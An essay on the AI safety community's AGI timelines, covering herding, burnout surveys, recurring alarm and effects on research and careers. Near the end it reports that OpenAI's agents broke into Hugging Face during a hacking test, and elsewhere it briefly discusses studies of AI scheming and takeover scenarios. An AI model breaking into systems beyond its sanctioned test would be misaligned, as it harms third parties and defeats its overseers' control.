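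Ahmed and colleagues are critics of the community. Their paper appeared in a special issue called "Ideologies of AI and the Consolidation of Power", and the issue's editors discussed it with Ahmed and another contributor in Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. But parts of their account match what sympathetic writers say. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* also describes researchers who built their own intellectual ecosystem outside the universities. It suggests that they left behind academia's baggage and perhaps some of its strengths.

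The ethnography is about how the community forms and maintains itself, which is a different question from what happens to members who disagree. A group can pass on its beliefs very efficiently and still treat dissenting members kindly.

### Why a lost job would be hard to see

These accounts include no specific job, grant or invitation that someone lost because of their timeline. They describe disrespect, suspicion about motives, a closed comment thread and a few unpleasant conversations, and people with short timelines report some of the same things. The accounts therefore give little support to the claim that the community penalises long timelines. They aren't strong evidence against it either, because few people would witness a penalty even if it were real.

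If a fellowship accepted 3% of applicants with short timelines but only 1.5% of equally good applicants with long ones, the discrimination would be severe. Yet of 1,000 applicants with long timelines, 985 would be rejected, and 970 of those would have been rejected anyway. The other 15 would have lost a place because of their timelines, but none of the 985 could tell whether they were among the 15. Anyone who complained would probably be wrong about their own case, even though the discrimination was real.

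The fellowship could check this in its own records, and with about 1,500 applicants of each kind it would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large. The bigger programmes may well have enough applicants, but they would also need to know each applicant's timeline and have a fair measure of ability, and applicants can guess which timeline the assessors would like to see. A cleaner test would remove any mention of timelines from half the applications before the assessors read them. If applicants with long timelines did better when assessors couldn't see their views, those views were reducing their chances of a place.

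Interviewing grantmakers would be cheaper. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked safety researchers for their own views rather than other people's, and whether the community had made any big mistakes. An interviewer could ask grantmakers just as directly whether an applicant's timeline has ever changed a funding decision. Grantmakers know about cases that applicants can't see. Only 30 to 60 people decide on AI safety grants worldwide, so one interviewer could talk to most of them in a few months, although some might not admit that timelines had affected their decisions, or might not have noticed.

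## Burnout and despair among people who expect AGI soon

In 2026 Spencer Greenberg, who runs the self-improvement website Clearer Thinking, surveyed people working on existential risk, AI, animal welfare and building the effective altruism community. He discussed the results with Luisa Rodriguez on the 80,000 Hours podcast. About 60 to 110 people answered each question. They were typically aged 25 to 45 and had spent less than ten years in their field.

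The median respondent ticked six psychological difficulties from a list. The most common was trouble switching off from work (68%), and 59% reported some experience of burnout. Just over half (52%) said their difficulties made them at least moderately less effective, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. But very few appeared to have major depression or generalised anxiety disorder. Greenberg concluded that most people found the work hard without becoming ill.

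The sample was small, and people chose whether to answer. Even if Greenberg had picked 80 people at random, the 59% would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Self-selection could matter more. If people who had experienced burnout were twice as likely to respond as others, the true rate would be about 42%. On the other hand, people who burned out and left the field are less likely to have seen the survey. Greenberg also noted that "burnout" can mean anything from losing motivation to being too stressed to function, and "some experience" of it may include a bad year long ago.

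The main weakness in the evidence that urgency causes burnout is that neither Greenberg nor Rodriguez mentions a question about timelines. The next best evidence would be a comparison between cause areas. People who work on animal welfare mostly don't have jobs that depend on when AGI arrives, so if they were as burned out as the AI safety respondents, short timelines would be less likely to be the main cause (though factory farming is distressing in its own way). Greenberg gave no breakdown by cause area on the podcast, and one might not have settled much, because with 40 people in each group he could reliably have detected only gaps of about 30 percentage points or more.

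A better survey would also ask how people expect AGI to turn out, since someone who expects it to kill everyone in 2045 may despair more than someone who thinks it will arrive in 2029 and cure ageing.

### Short contracts or high stakes

Julian Hazell, who works in AI safety and says he shares the anxiety, wrote about the survey on the EA Forum. He assumed that the AI safety respondents were similar to the rest of the sample or worse off, but hadn't checked. He also asked an AI model, Claude Fable 5, for a rough estimate of how much output the field loses to mental health problems. The estimate was 6% to 7%, with an 80% interval from about 3% to 13%. Hazell had only skimmed the model's reasoning, and guessed that the real loss was larger.

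Nobody has measured how much output is lost, and the survey figures Greenberg gave don't show how much a "moderate" effect reduces a person's work. If the 52% who reported being less effective each lost an eighth of their output, the total loss would be 6.5%, but assuming a quarter or a twentieth would be just as easy to defend.

One commenter doubted that the work was unusually harmful. People may like to think they are suffering under the weight of the world's fate, the commenter suggested, when the cause is long hours, competition for status and uncertain careers. With the help of a GPT model, the commenter collected figures from studies of PhD students and postdocs:

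| Problem | Greenberg's respondents | Early-career academics |
|---|---|---|
| Impostor syndrome | 60% | 42% had frequent impostor thoughts |
| Anxiety | 54% reported anxiety or worry | 17% to 39% had symptoms, depending on the study |
| Considered leaving | 45%, including cutting back | 51%, because of mental health |
| Loneliness | 32%, including isolation | 24% were severely lonely, during the pandemic |
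| Depression | 29%, including hopelessness | 24% to 26.5% had symptoms |

These figures are only roughly comparable. The 17% for anxiety and the 24% for depression are the shares of people who met a study's threshold for clinically significant symptoms, which is a stricter standard than ticking "anxiety or worry" on a list. By that standard, Greenberg's respondents may have been healthier than the average PhD student, since very few of them appeared to have a disorder.

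Another commenter drew the opposite conclusion from the comparison. Academia is notorious for low pay, poor job security and too few posts for its PhDs. AI safety is comparatively well funded, so if people in it feel as bad as postdocs, something else must be wearing them down, perhaps the constant thought of catastrophe.

The first commenter replied that plenty of people in AI safety lack job security too. Many fellowships last only nine weeks to five months, while postdocs tend to have funding for years. When a fellowship ends, fellows apply for an extension, a grant or another fellowship. Of 647 people who had completed one of nine fellowships, 21.5% had also done another. MATS, a research fellowship, checked on 18 people five months after they had finished an extension of the programme and found that six were doing independent research, three worked at established organisations and three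 were unemployed.

This weakens the argument that AI safety work must place a special burden on people, but it doesn't show that job insecurity explains their distress. Comparisons within the field would be more informative. A permanent employee at Anthropic and a fellow on a three-month stipend may expect AGI equally soon and have the same fears about it, but the fellow may be much less sure of being able to pay next year's rent. Short contracts would be the likelier cause if burnout were concentrated among fellows, while equal burnout among permanent staff would point to the stakes or the workload.

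A third commenter pointed out that believing the work matters enormously makes people anxious, but also leads them to change careers and work hard. The field could therefore lose the people it wants to keep if it reduces their anxiety by persuading them that less is at stake.

### Always on alert

Rodriguez also spoke to a couple of therapists who mostly treat people working on existential risk. They said that learning about the risks can feel exciting at first, because people have found something important that few others are working on. Some then settle into a mild but permanent state of emergency, compulsively checking the news and feeling that they mustn't slow down. Rodriguez suggested that a new AI model, or an interview in which someone announces shorter timelines, could set this off.

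Greenberg thinks checking the news can keep the fear going. He has a friend who flies regularly but is still terrified of it, because he checks the weather constantly and cancels unless it is perfect. The friend learns only that flying is safe if he watches the weather. In the same way, someone who reads every new forecast may feel that she is holding the danger off by watching it. Greenberg guesses at least 97% of alarming articles only remind people of a danger they already knew about. He recommends choosing a few trusted sources and ignoring the rest.

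For timelines, this advice has a drawback, since colleagues who rely on the same few sources will tend to make the same errors. But it is probably still worth following for someone whose job doesn't require her own forecast.

Deference may also make anxiety harder to treat. In cognitive behavioural therapy, therapists often ask anxious clients to weigh the evidence for and against what they fear. Greenberg thinks this doesn't help people who worry about existential risk, because they have already thought hard about the evidence and concluded that the danger is real. They may have done so for the danger itself, but many of the people in Clarke's survey had taken their dates for AGI from someone else. A person who knows only that a forecaster said "2030" might be relieved to learn that he also saw a substantial chance of AGI arriving after 2050.

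Other patients feel guilty whenever they rest. In the survey, 56% reported guilt about their work, and one respondent wrote that "no amount of work registers as enough". Rodriguez said she found it hard to rest mainly because of the good she could be doing, but admitted she also wanted people to admire her for working hard. Greenberg thinks a community that values doing the most good can lead its members to compete over who pushes themselves hardest, even past the point where anyone admires it. This is also social pressure, though about effort rather than forecasts. According to the therapists, people who push themselves this way can end up alternating between frantic work and collapse.

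It is harder to stop when everyone nearby does the same work. A participant in a 2026 residency at Constellation, the shared office in Berkeley, described people who talked about AI safety over lunch, went home to housemates who worked on AI and then met the same crowd at evening events. One resident had arrived well connected and nearly certain about moving into the field, but burned out quickly and went back towards a conventional career. The participant didn't think workload alone explained the burnout. Greenberg, who lives in New York, was shocked that people he met on visits to the Bay Area couldn't have a single conversation about anything but AI.

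People outside the field don't always help. Among Greenberg's respondents, 32% reported loneliness or isolation, and 28% reported relationship difficulties connected to their work. The therapists said that friends and relatives may see patients as alarmists or cult members. A psychotherapist who treats people in AI safety has published descriptions of some clients' problems, with details changed. One client had begun to wonder whether there was any point in exercising or flossing his teeth. Another client's previous therapist had treated her fear of AI as irrational, which made her more anxious.

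Friends inside the field can also fall out. Rodriguez gathered from the therapists that some patients could no longer relate to their closest friends because of disagreements over questions like whether superintelligent AI is two years away or twenty, or whether a safety researcher should work at a company like OpenAI. It is unclear from this account whether people with long timelines lose more friends this way than people with short ones.

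### Too many hours or too little hope

The forum post *Burnout, depression, and AI safety* argues that burnout in the field usually comes from hopelessness rather than overwork, because people are working on something they don't expect to succeed and think they will die if it fails. The post describes many people who took weeks or months off and returned with the same problem.

This is one person's observation, and people whose holidays worked had less reason to say so. But if the explanation is right, burnout should depend more on whether people think their work can succeed than on how long they work, which can be tested. In an argument about working hours on LessWrong, one commenter similarly blamed burnout on effort that stops producing results or rewards. Another said that working more than 40 hours a week soon makes people less productive, and that a colleague who defended 70-hour weeks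 was talking like a consultant on the way to burnout. The colleague answered that he and people he knew had worked such hours for much longer than the twelve weeks the commenter thought possible. A third commenter had looked at the research and thought it supported only a weak assumption that long hours are harmful, which personal experience should easily override.

Some of Greenberg's respondents found that their anxiety fell once they started working on the problem. A couple complained that they had no way to report that the work had *improved* their mental health. So joining the field may help some people who were already frightened about AI, even if its members are more anxious than the public. To find out whether the work itself is harmful, researchers would have to compare people in the field with equally worried people in other jobs.

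Short timelines could plausibly contribute to burnout and despair by making people feel hopeless about their work. If a research programme needs eight years and AGI is three years away, the researcher has good reason to think she won't finish. But how hopeless people feel depends on the project as well as the date. A campaigner with the same timeline might have much more hope if she thinks a treaty could pass in two years.

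Hopelessness can also be a symptom of depression rather than its cause. According to the forum post, a person is probably depressed if she feels hopeless about everything, including plans unrelated to AI, or if her mood has collapsed even though she gave AI safety the same poor odds for years and felt fine. Both checks are sensible, but they rely on people remembering their old moods and forecasts accurately. Lifland's uncertainty about why he changed his mind suggests this is difficult.

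Kokotajlo gave the clearest individual report of a changed forecast affecting someone's mood. In 2025 he said it had been "really nice, psychologically" to see his timelines lengthen, after they had not done so from 2020 to 2024. He described relief, not recovery from burnout, and he later shortened his timelines again. A LessWrong user in the same discussion reported no such effect. He thought he would work about as hard if his timelines were five years shorter or fifteen years longer, and he attributed his past spells of burnout mostly to his working environment and his own mistakes.

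### Only three more years

Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, thinks some people cope by treating a forecast as an end date. She suspects that many people she knows repeat "three years" to themselves like a mantra, meaning they only have to hold out until then, when they will either have succeeded or be dead. Some are so burned out, she writes, that they can begin to see an upside to dying.

Elmore has also seen urgency lead people to do worse work. Volunteers get frustrated with protests because they start small and need a lot of cooperation. They would rather make a video that might go viral in days. They accuse her of not taking the problem seriously because her strategy needs three to six years, although it is meant to produce benefits along the way. She concludes that they want her to panic, but some may simply disagree with her about tactics.

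One reader asked Elmore whether she was saying that nobody should prepare for AGI arriving very soon. She replied by asking whether people were really preparing or just panicking and talking themselves out of anything that would take too long. She argued that if nothing they could do in three years would help, they should work on something slower.

Three years is a bad planning horizon even for people with very short timelines. Forecaster A, whose median was 2033, gave AGI an 18% chance of arriving by the end of 2029. If she starts working at the end of 2026 at a pace she can sustain for only three years, then by her own forecast there is an 82% chance that she will be exhausted while her work is still needed. Kokotajlo's median in April 2026 was about mid-2029, so even he thought there was roughly an even chance that AGI was more than about three years away.

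A burst of effort could still make sense if the next few years matter more than later ones, for example because people might have more influence over AI before governments and companies settle their policies. But that argument supports working hard while a particular decision is open, and it allows for rest when none is pending. It doesn't require believing that the struggle will be over by a certain date.

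### The alarm of April 2022

Some writers describe repeated waves of alarm in the community. The best-documented began in April 2022, when Google announced PaLM, a large language model, and OpenAI released DALL-E 2, an image generator. Around the same time, Yudkowsky wrote in his "Death with Dignity" post that humanity was so unlikely to survive that people should aim to fail with more dignity.

That month, the forum post *It's time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022) estimated a more than 30% chance that the world had only three to seven years left before AI became extremely dangerous. *When Can/Should We Pull the Plug?* (2022), on the widely read economics blog Marginal Revolution, quoted the post and carried its warning beyond the community.

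On 10 April the author retracted the post, calling it "rash and ill-conceived", and apologised. He said he had been trying to express exasperation at the recent news. He stood by his estimate of how likely human-level AI was, but no longer thought an alarm would produce the careful, coordinated effort needed. He told readers they should probably trust his opinions less in future.

One sceptic strongly disagreed that AGI had more than a 10% chance of arriving within ten years, and many readers upvoted the response, so the community in 2022 did not simply reward whoever was most frightened. Three years later, another reader went too far in arguing that the alarm had been right and its critics wrong because people who had bet against short timelines had lost. AI had passed the benchmark and mathematics tests in one bet, but not two tests of what it could do in the real world. The window of three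 to seven years also runs until April 2029. Still, the author seems to have been frightened by something real, since forecasters in and outside the community soon shortened their timelines as well.

Ruby Bloom, a LessWrong writer, responded to the same events with a short guide to coping, which advised readers to think for themselves, be gentle with themselves and not act rashly. In *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* (2025), he admitted that the first guide hadn't been a full answer. By then he had a daughter, and he wrote that he didn't know whether "she even gets an adolescence". He compared his situation to having a terminally ill relative, except that everyone he loved had the illness.

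He recommends accepting painful feelings rather than fighting them, and continuing to enjoy meals, art and time with his child while they last. But he refuses to feel better by changing his beliefs or avoiding the subject. *Burnout, depression, and AI safety*, by contrast, suggests that people spend more time with hopeful friends and a few minutes a day imagining their plans succeeding. It argues that people who live among the hopeless will find it hard to hope. This may well work, but it deliberately uses social influence to change one's expectations. Writing down a forecast first would help a person tell later whether new evidence or her friends' influence changed it.

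Bloom despairs partly because he thinks catastrophe is likely. He put the chance at perhaps 90% to 95%, mainly because he thinks the people building AI don't take the danger seriously enough. Short timelines add to his despair, since he used to think there was much more time to solve the technical and political problems.

He also warns that depression makes every prediction look worse, and that certainty about doom can be more comfortable than uncertainty because bad news no longer hurts. If he is right, some people may have short timelines partly because they are depressed.

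One of Bloom's readers had panic attacks for months after an illness and a run of AI news made him feel mortal for the first time. Another thought insisting on looking at doom resembled an obsessive-compulsive ritual, and suggested privately spending a few minutes making the best case that the danger was close to zero. Bloom thinks most of the world pays far too little attention to the danger and that his own excessive attention might help to balance it. That could justify some worrying in public, but it doesn't justify losing sleep.

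### Rising alarm, or the same alarm again

*AI 2027* and Bloom's second guide appeared in the same month in spring 2025. That June, Valentine, a long-standing member of the rationalist community, published *Consider chilling out in 2028* (2025), which asks LessWrong to pause and reconsider its focus on doom if the situation in January 2028 feels basically the same as it did when he wrote the post.

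Valentine compares the community's alarm to a Shepard tone, a looping sound that seems to rise forever. He expects people in 2028 to say that timelines turned out a little longer than they thought, but that AGI is now very close. To explain this pattern, he theorizes that people with very early emotional wounds express their pain by describing the world as terrifying, and then feel heard when others agree. He admits that the theory may be wrong and would be hard to disprove.

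Valentine argues against frightening people about AI. Alarm helps people escape a burning house, but if the house is sinking into quicksand over decades, people who stay alarmed will end up exhausted, scared and still trapped. He thinks the community has responded as if to a fire for about twenty years, and he blames this for burnout and for dishonest behaviour by people who felt the stakes excused it.

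Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, answered that 2028 was too early. Most people he knew with reasonably short timelines thought AGI would most likely come between 2032 and 2037, so he estimated that Valentine's deadline made no sense for about 80% of people's forecasts. The summit attendees' median of 2033 supports his claim.

How much a year without AGI should change someone's forecast depends on how they had spread their probability across all years. If 2028 ended without AGI, forecaster A would have to remove the 10% she had given to AGI arriving by then and rescale the rest. Her median would move from the end of 2033 to about the spring of 2037, assuming her remaining probability is spread evenly between 2033 and 2060. Forecaster B, who gave AGI only a 1% chance of arriving by then, would move his median by a few months at most. Another commenter pointed out that neither would have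 good grounds to stop worrying about AI, because a delay is weak evidence of how dangerous AGI will be when it comes.

Valentine was surprised by Habryka's dates because almost everything he heard came from people who expected AGI within a few years. A commenter explained that *AI 2027* and a similar essay had received far more publicity than forecasts of later dates. Habryka agreed that coverage was biased towards very short timelines, and expected this bias to cause conflict when the predicted dates passed. He would have liked to help with an equally polished scenario for a later date. A consensus that doesn't exist, like the one AE Studio's respondents imagined, could therefore frighten a newcomer.

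Valentine replied that he was instead asking what people would observe in 2028 if the focus on doom came from emotional distress rather than from the evidence. Nobody in the exchange found a clean test, but one commenter suggested looking at what people talk about. He argued that timelines affect people emotionally more than they matter for deciding what to do, so a community that discusses them more than their usefulness warrants is probably responding to the emotion.

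The published forecasts offer another partial test of Valentine's prediction, because a looping alarm should always put AGI about the same distance away. Kokotajlo's median got closer between November 2020 and January 2024, going from about ten years away to three or four. Since then it has moved out to about five years away and back to about three. This fits Valentine's prediction a little, but two years is a short time, and Kokotajlo was mostly responding to evidence about AI.

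METR later reported that in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. After the break-in, a LessWrong writer noticed that some people had begun to say "we are in the endgame", though he thought the feeling was still rather rare. He expected it to spread after worse incidents and feared that desperate people would do harmful things. People can make terrible decisions in a real emergency, so his concern applies even if they are right about AI.

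Posts from 2022, 2025 and 2026 show that some members were in despair, but they don't establish that the community as a whole swings between panic and calm. Nobody has measured the community's mood at regular intervals, and people are more likely to write a post when they are terrified than when their mood hasn't changed. Each burst of alarm also followed news about AI that could worry a calm person.

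Several readers asked why anyone should wait until 2028 to take better care of themselves. One thought most people should relax now and work harder as the end approached, and said burnout was a big reason he had decided to slow down. Valentine agreed. He had suggested a later date only because he didn't think relaxing in 2025 was a real option.

### Getting help

Greenberg asked respondents what had helped them most. Therapy, medication and talking to friends and family had the highest rates of mention among people who had tried them. When he asked what advice they would give someone like themselves entering the field, many recommended working at a sustainable pace, having friends outside the field and getting help before reaching a crisis. These suggestions are reasonable, but people who recovered for other reasons may credit whatever they were doing at the time.

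Plenty of professionals seem willing to treat people in this community. An online directory for effective altruists lists 80 providers, yet one coach with nearly five years' experience had received only about a dozen enquiries from the community outside conferences, and had taken on fewer than half of them. Hazell hadn't found such lists very helpful when he was looking for a therapist, and would like a vetted network of clinicians who already understand the work. Such a network would help clients like the woman whose therapist thought her fear was irrational, but its therapists might share their clients' assumptions so completely that they never question them.

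Peer support has a similar drawback, although colleagues understand the fear without lengthy explanations, and a confidentiality agreement may prevent someone from telling an outside therapist the details of their work. A LessWrong commenter warned that when the same people are someone's colleagues, friends and mental health support group, it begins to resemble a cult. A member who came to doubt the group's timeline would have to tell the people she relied on for comfort. Many fellowships now employ someone to look after participants' wellbeing, but one observer says these staff usually have too little time to do more than react to crises.

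Rethink Wellbeing, a nonprofit, runs free peer-guided groups in which participants practise cognitive behavioural therapy. A grant from an effective altruism fund pays for the groups. The organisation planned to recruit more people from AI safety for a round in November 2026. One of its staff said that participants in earlier rounds, which were for ambitious altruists in general, seemed to gain four to eight productive hours per week.

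Four to eight hours is 10% to 20% of a 40-hour week. In the earlier calculation, where half the field lost an eighth of its output, each affected person lost five hours a week. To produce a gain that size, Rethink Wellbeing's programme would have to undo most or all of that loss. That is possible, but the figure comes from the organisation that runs the programme, and people tend to sign up when they feel worst, so many would have improved in the following months anyway.

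Rethink Wellbeing could test how its programme affects mood and timelines by randomly assigning applicants to start immediately or three months later. It would record everyone's timelines at the start and again after three months, and compare the two groups before the second one begins. If the programme improved people's moods and lengthened their timelines, low mood had probably been making AGI seem closer. If their moods improved but their timelines stayed the same, that would show that people can expect AGI soon without being miserable about it.

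## How shared timelines shape research and careers

People who expect AGI soon have good reason to prefer work that produces results soon. The AI safety community is doing too much of this work only if the share exceeds what its own beliefs justify, so it helps to know what share those beliefs would justify.

### How much effort to bet on early AGI

Suppose a funder divides its money between two kinds of work. Short-term work, such as testing current AI models for dangerous abilities, pays off only if AGI comes early. Long-term work, such as founding a research field, pays off only if AGI comes late. Let p be the chance that AGI comes early, and let L be the leverage of early work, meaning how many times as much each unit of effort matters if AGI comes early. Returns are logarithmic, so each doubling of effort adds the same amount of value. If the funder gives a share s to short-term work,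 the expected value is

pL ln(s) + (1 − p) ln(1 − s)

This is highest when an extra dollar does as much good in either kind of work, which happens at

s = pL / (pL + (1 − p))

| Chance of early AGI (p) | Leverage (L) | Best share for short-term work |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1 | 40% |
| 40% | 2 | 57% |
| 40% | 6 | 80% |
| 80% | 1 | 80% |

If herding raises a community's estimate of p from 40% to 80%, the share it gives to short-term work doubles. But a community whose estimate stayed at 40% would choose the same split if it thought early effort mattered six times as much. Someone who sees only how the money is divided can't tell these communities apart.

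In the model, if the right share for short-term work is 40% and L is 1, spending 80% on it is as bad as losing about a third of the whole budget, and the next dollar would do six times as much good in long-term work. Spending 50% is only as bad as losing 2%. So a community loses little if it is somewhat wrong about timelines, but much more if its members share a large error.

### Does work matter more if AGI comes soon?

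In a comment on Ord's essay about broad timelines, one reader agreed that people should keep a wide range of dates in mind, but thought most people should still focus on short timelines. The reader argued that each person's work matters more now because few people work on the problem. If AGI comes soon, the reader added, today's companies and techniques will probably produce it, so researchers can focus on those. The reader also thought that early AGI would be more dangerous, so safety work could remove more risk, and that people reason better about the near future.

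The commenter put the chance of fully automated AI research at perhaps 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. They had stayed close to their independent impression to avoid starting a cascade. They said that deferring more to others would widen their distribution but make little difference to the conclusion.

They also claimed that work aimed at short timelines is usually still useful if AGI comes late, whereas work aimed at long timelines helps less if AGI comes early. Suppose an hour of short-term work is worth half an hour of long-term work if AGI comes late. With p at 40% and L at 1, the best share for short-term work in the model then rises from 40% to 80%, even without herding or extra leverage. Half may be about right for training a new researcher on current models, since she keeps her skills, but it is probably too high for a detailed plan to secure one company's current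 system.

Leverage can also decide an individual career. The newsletter Multiplier considers someone who could spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy. The degree would make her 40% more effective each year until 2036 and make no difference after that. It uses rough figures from Greenblatt for when people will make the important decisions about AI: 15% before 2029, 25% from 2029 to 2032, 20% from 2033 to 2036, and 40% later.

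If she starts work immediately, she is around for 60% of the decisions before the degree stops mattering. If she takes the degree, she misses the first 15%, but her extra effectiveness makes the remaining 45% worth 63%, so the degree is slightly better. If work before 2029 matters three times as much, though, starting immediately scores 90 and the degree scores 63. The degree would then have to double her effectiveness to make up for the lost time.

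Multiplier took the factor of three from a 2024 internal survey on a slightly different question, and says its multipliers may be totally wrong. But in this example the degree is the worse choice whenever the factor exceeds 1.2. A person can therefore have a decent reason to skip a master's without holding an extreme view of leverage or a very short median timeline.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) argues that people also have to ask how good the future would be if they prevented an AI takeover. It compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 world, society would have little time to deal with other dangers, such as a small group using AI to seize power. In the 2045 world, society would have had more time to prepare, but China would be more likely to lead in AI, which Forethought expects would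 make a good future less likely.

Its two researchers each estimated the chance of a very good future if humanity avoids takeover. One estimated 21% for 2027, 27% for 2035 and 14% for 2045, and the other estimated 4.4%, 6.8% and 4.3%. By these estimates, preventing a takeover is worth about 30% to 50% more in 2035 than in 2027. Someone who could reduce the risk by one percentage point in 2035 should therefore focus on 2027 only if she could reduce the risk in 2027 by at least 1.3 to 1.5 points.

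Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start immediately may well meet this condition. For funders, it favours dates closer to 2035, because there would not be enough good projects, or people to do them, to absorb a sudden rush of tens of billions of dollars. For work on making the future better once humanity has avoided a takeover, it tentatively recommends planning for 2045. The summit attendees split in a similar way, and those with later medians wanted to move resources away from takeover risk.

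The two researchers differ by a factor of four to five in their overall estimates for 2027 and 2035, and they write that they could easily have reached a different ranking on another day. But they agree with the commenter about people already able to do safety research, who are a large group. They disagree more about money and about people who work on problems other than takeover.

Growth complicates both arguments. Forethought notes that effective altruism has historically grown by 10% to 25% a year. At that rate, resources in 2035 would be about two to six times those of 2027. The community could then do more, but each additional person would matter less, which is partly why people expect their work to have a large effect now. Short-term work would also stop being neglected if thousands of people each chose it because it seemed neglected, without checking what the others had chosen.

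### What has grown, and why

Ord suspects that the AI safety community has gone beyond insuring against early AGI and is betting on it, though he admits it is hard to know everything the community is working on. One of his readers saw the opposite problem in work on AI problems other than alignment. The reader had found almost no research on how to solve these problems if AGI came soon. Research on these problems rests on an unstated assumption of long timelines, and the reader thought the community should do more to delay AGI instead.

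More people want to work in the field, but shorter timelines are only one possible cause. Applications to MATS, a research fellowship, rose about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer. Over the same period, AI became famous and safety funding grew. Interest also rose in ordinary computer science departments, where students have less contact with the community's forecasters. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, calls the subject "super, super hot" and says academia has no shortage of students. Students may choose it because they expect AGI in 2030, or because AI already matters and funding is available.

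Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks produce their answers, has grown rapidly too. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, considers the surge misguided and attributes it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Saphra and her co-author Sarah Wiegreffe offered joking explanations: students need advisors, funders need grant recipients, and "There is free pizza." None of these explanations depends on when AGI will arrive. Google DeepMind has since effectively pulled back from some of its work in the area.

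Transformer raises the concern that research clusters in a few areas because funders, companies and researchers are so closely connected. Coefficient Giving alone has put more than $205 million into work on transformative AI since January 2024. Researchers may therefore converge on topics much as they do on timelines, but working on the same topic isn't evidence that they expect transformative AI at the same time.

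Better AI models also change what people can study. A researcher who wanted to know whether an AI would deceive its developers had little to test before models could hold a conversation and carry out plans. Once they could, she might have dropped an abstract project to study them, even if she expected AGI in 2060.

The most direct evidence that timelines affect research comes from a technical safety researcher's reply to *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated* (Brundage, 2022). If AGI were five years away, he wrote, he would try to scale up the most promising existing methods, "warts and all". With ten years, he would look for new ideas that others could scale up later. With twenty, he would spend more time mentoring people and clarifying the problems. He guessed that a quarter to a half of safety researchers would also find better timeline estimates useful for choosing technical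 problems.

He was describing what he would do, not what he had done, and he was guessing about his colleagues. But his account suggests a way to separate the causes. A survey could ask researchers at the same organisation, with the same funding and access to the same models, for their timelines and how long they expect their current projects to take. If those with shorter timelines had chosen much shorter projects, timelines would be a more likely cause than money or better models.

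### Posting instead of publishing

Many AI safety researchers publish first on LessWrong or the more selective Alignment Forum, and some never submit the work to a journal or conference. Transformer reports that people whose timelines are shrinking are reluctant to write papers. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, says someone who expects AGI to take off within two years might think, "We can't be standing around writing." Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety organisation Apollo Research, says even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he compares to three years in other fields.

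For someone who thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next two years, a three-month delay has a 12.5% chance of making a finding come too late. For forecaster A, whose median forecast is 2033, the chance is only 1% to 2%. So the date of AGI is a strong reason to hurry only for people with extremely short timelines. Hobbhahn's complaint applies on any timeline, because a finding about one AI model may be out of date when the next model comes out.

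Machine learning researchers outside the community also post papers before review. Adam Gleave, the founder of the safety organisation FAR.AI, says that by the time a conference starts, people have usually seen its big papers on Twitter. Peer review in computer science also has problems, since reviewers are unpaid and overworked, and some have ChatGPT do their reviews.

In 2023 the AI professor David Krueger listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing in the usual machine learning venues. They said that they already worked with everyone they wanted to reach, that they didn't know how to write such papers, and that they were too busy and nobody wanted to write them. Only being busy might be related to timelines, since the other reasons are common in small groups that no longer need outsiders.

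The drawback is that fewer outsiders examine the work. Some researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability ignore mainstream venues and reinvent existing methods. Other researchers warned that studies of scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues its own aims, might repeat the mistakes of scientists who tried to teach language to apes fifty years ago. Those scientists wanted to see language and read too much into what the apes did. The critics noted that most papers claiming to find scheming come from a small, overlapping set of people who have argued that AGI could be near. These people are also likely to review one another's work informally.

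Forum discussion can be a serious check on research, and it is often faster than journal review. titotal's critique of the *AI 2027* model appeared on a forum two months after the scenario was published, when a journal might still have been looking for reviewers. But forum readers choose what to check, and many of them already share the writer's assumptions. A researcher can get both kinds of scrutiny by posting a paper immediately and also submitting it to a journal. She still has to spend time writing it properly, but she doesn't have to hold back the result during review.

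AI companies restrict publication for reasons unrelated to timelines. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for anything unflattering, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. Another former researcher there said the company demanded much less evidence for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its dangers. A researcher at such a company may avoid a slow or awkward project because of the review process rather than because they expect AGI soon.

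### Fellowships, degrees and savings

The growth of fellowships lasting a few months is weak evidence that belief in short timelines is shaping careers. These fellowships seem suited to people who think there is no time for a PhD, but they also let funders support many fellows for the price of one long research post. People from other professions can use them to try safety research without giving up years of income. Their growth does make a short route into the field available to anyone who wants one.

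Forecaster A would give about a 42% chance that AGI arrives before the end of a six-year PhD begun in late 2026. That is a large discount on the value of finishing the degree, but it applies less to the papers students publish and the colleagues they meet along the way. Ord estimates that if a person's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be the best about half the time after accounting for AGI. After publishing *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, he thought AGI was too close for another book. He now thinks he gave that argument too much weight, a mistake he warns others against.

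Some students have left their degrees. Futurism's *AGI In the Sky*, retelling an August 2025 Forbes story, describes Alice Blair, who enrolled at MIT in 2023. "I was concerned I might not be alive to graduate because of AGI," she said. She took a job as a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety and had no plans to return to MIT. Nikola Jurkovic, who worked with Lifland on the *AI 2027* timelines model, was sympathetic to leaving.

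A four-year degree would have ended in 2027. Even Kokotajlo gave AGI only about a 10% chance of arriving by then, and AGI might not kill anyone in its first year. That leaves a risk of a few per cent of dying before graduation, which is still frightening. But leaving university reduces that risk only if the student does something more useful with her time. Blair may have done so by joining a safety organisation, whereas a student who left only to enjoy the remaining years would be depending entirely on the forecast date being right.

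The Multiplier post's writer is on a four-year leave from a master's degree and probably won't go back. As the earlier example showed, leaving a degree can be reasonable even for someone who thinks AGI will probably come after 2030. Journalists look for striking stories, and individual cases like these don't show how many students have left, or how many would have left anyway for an interesting job in a booming industry.

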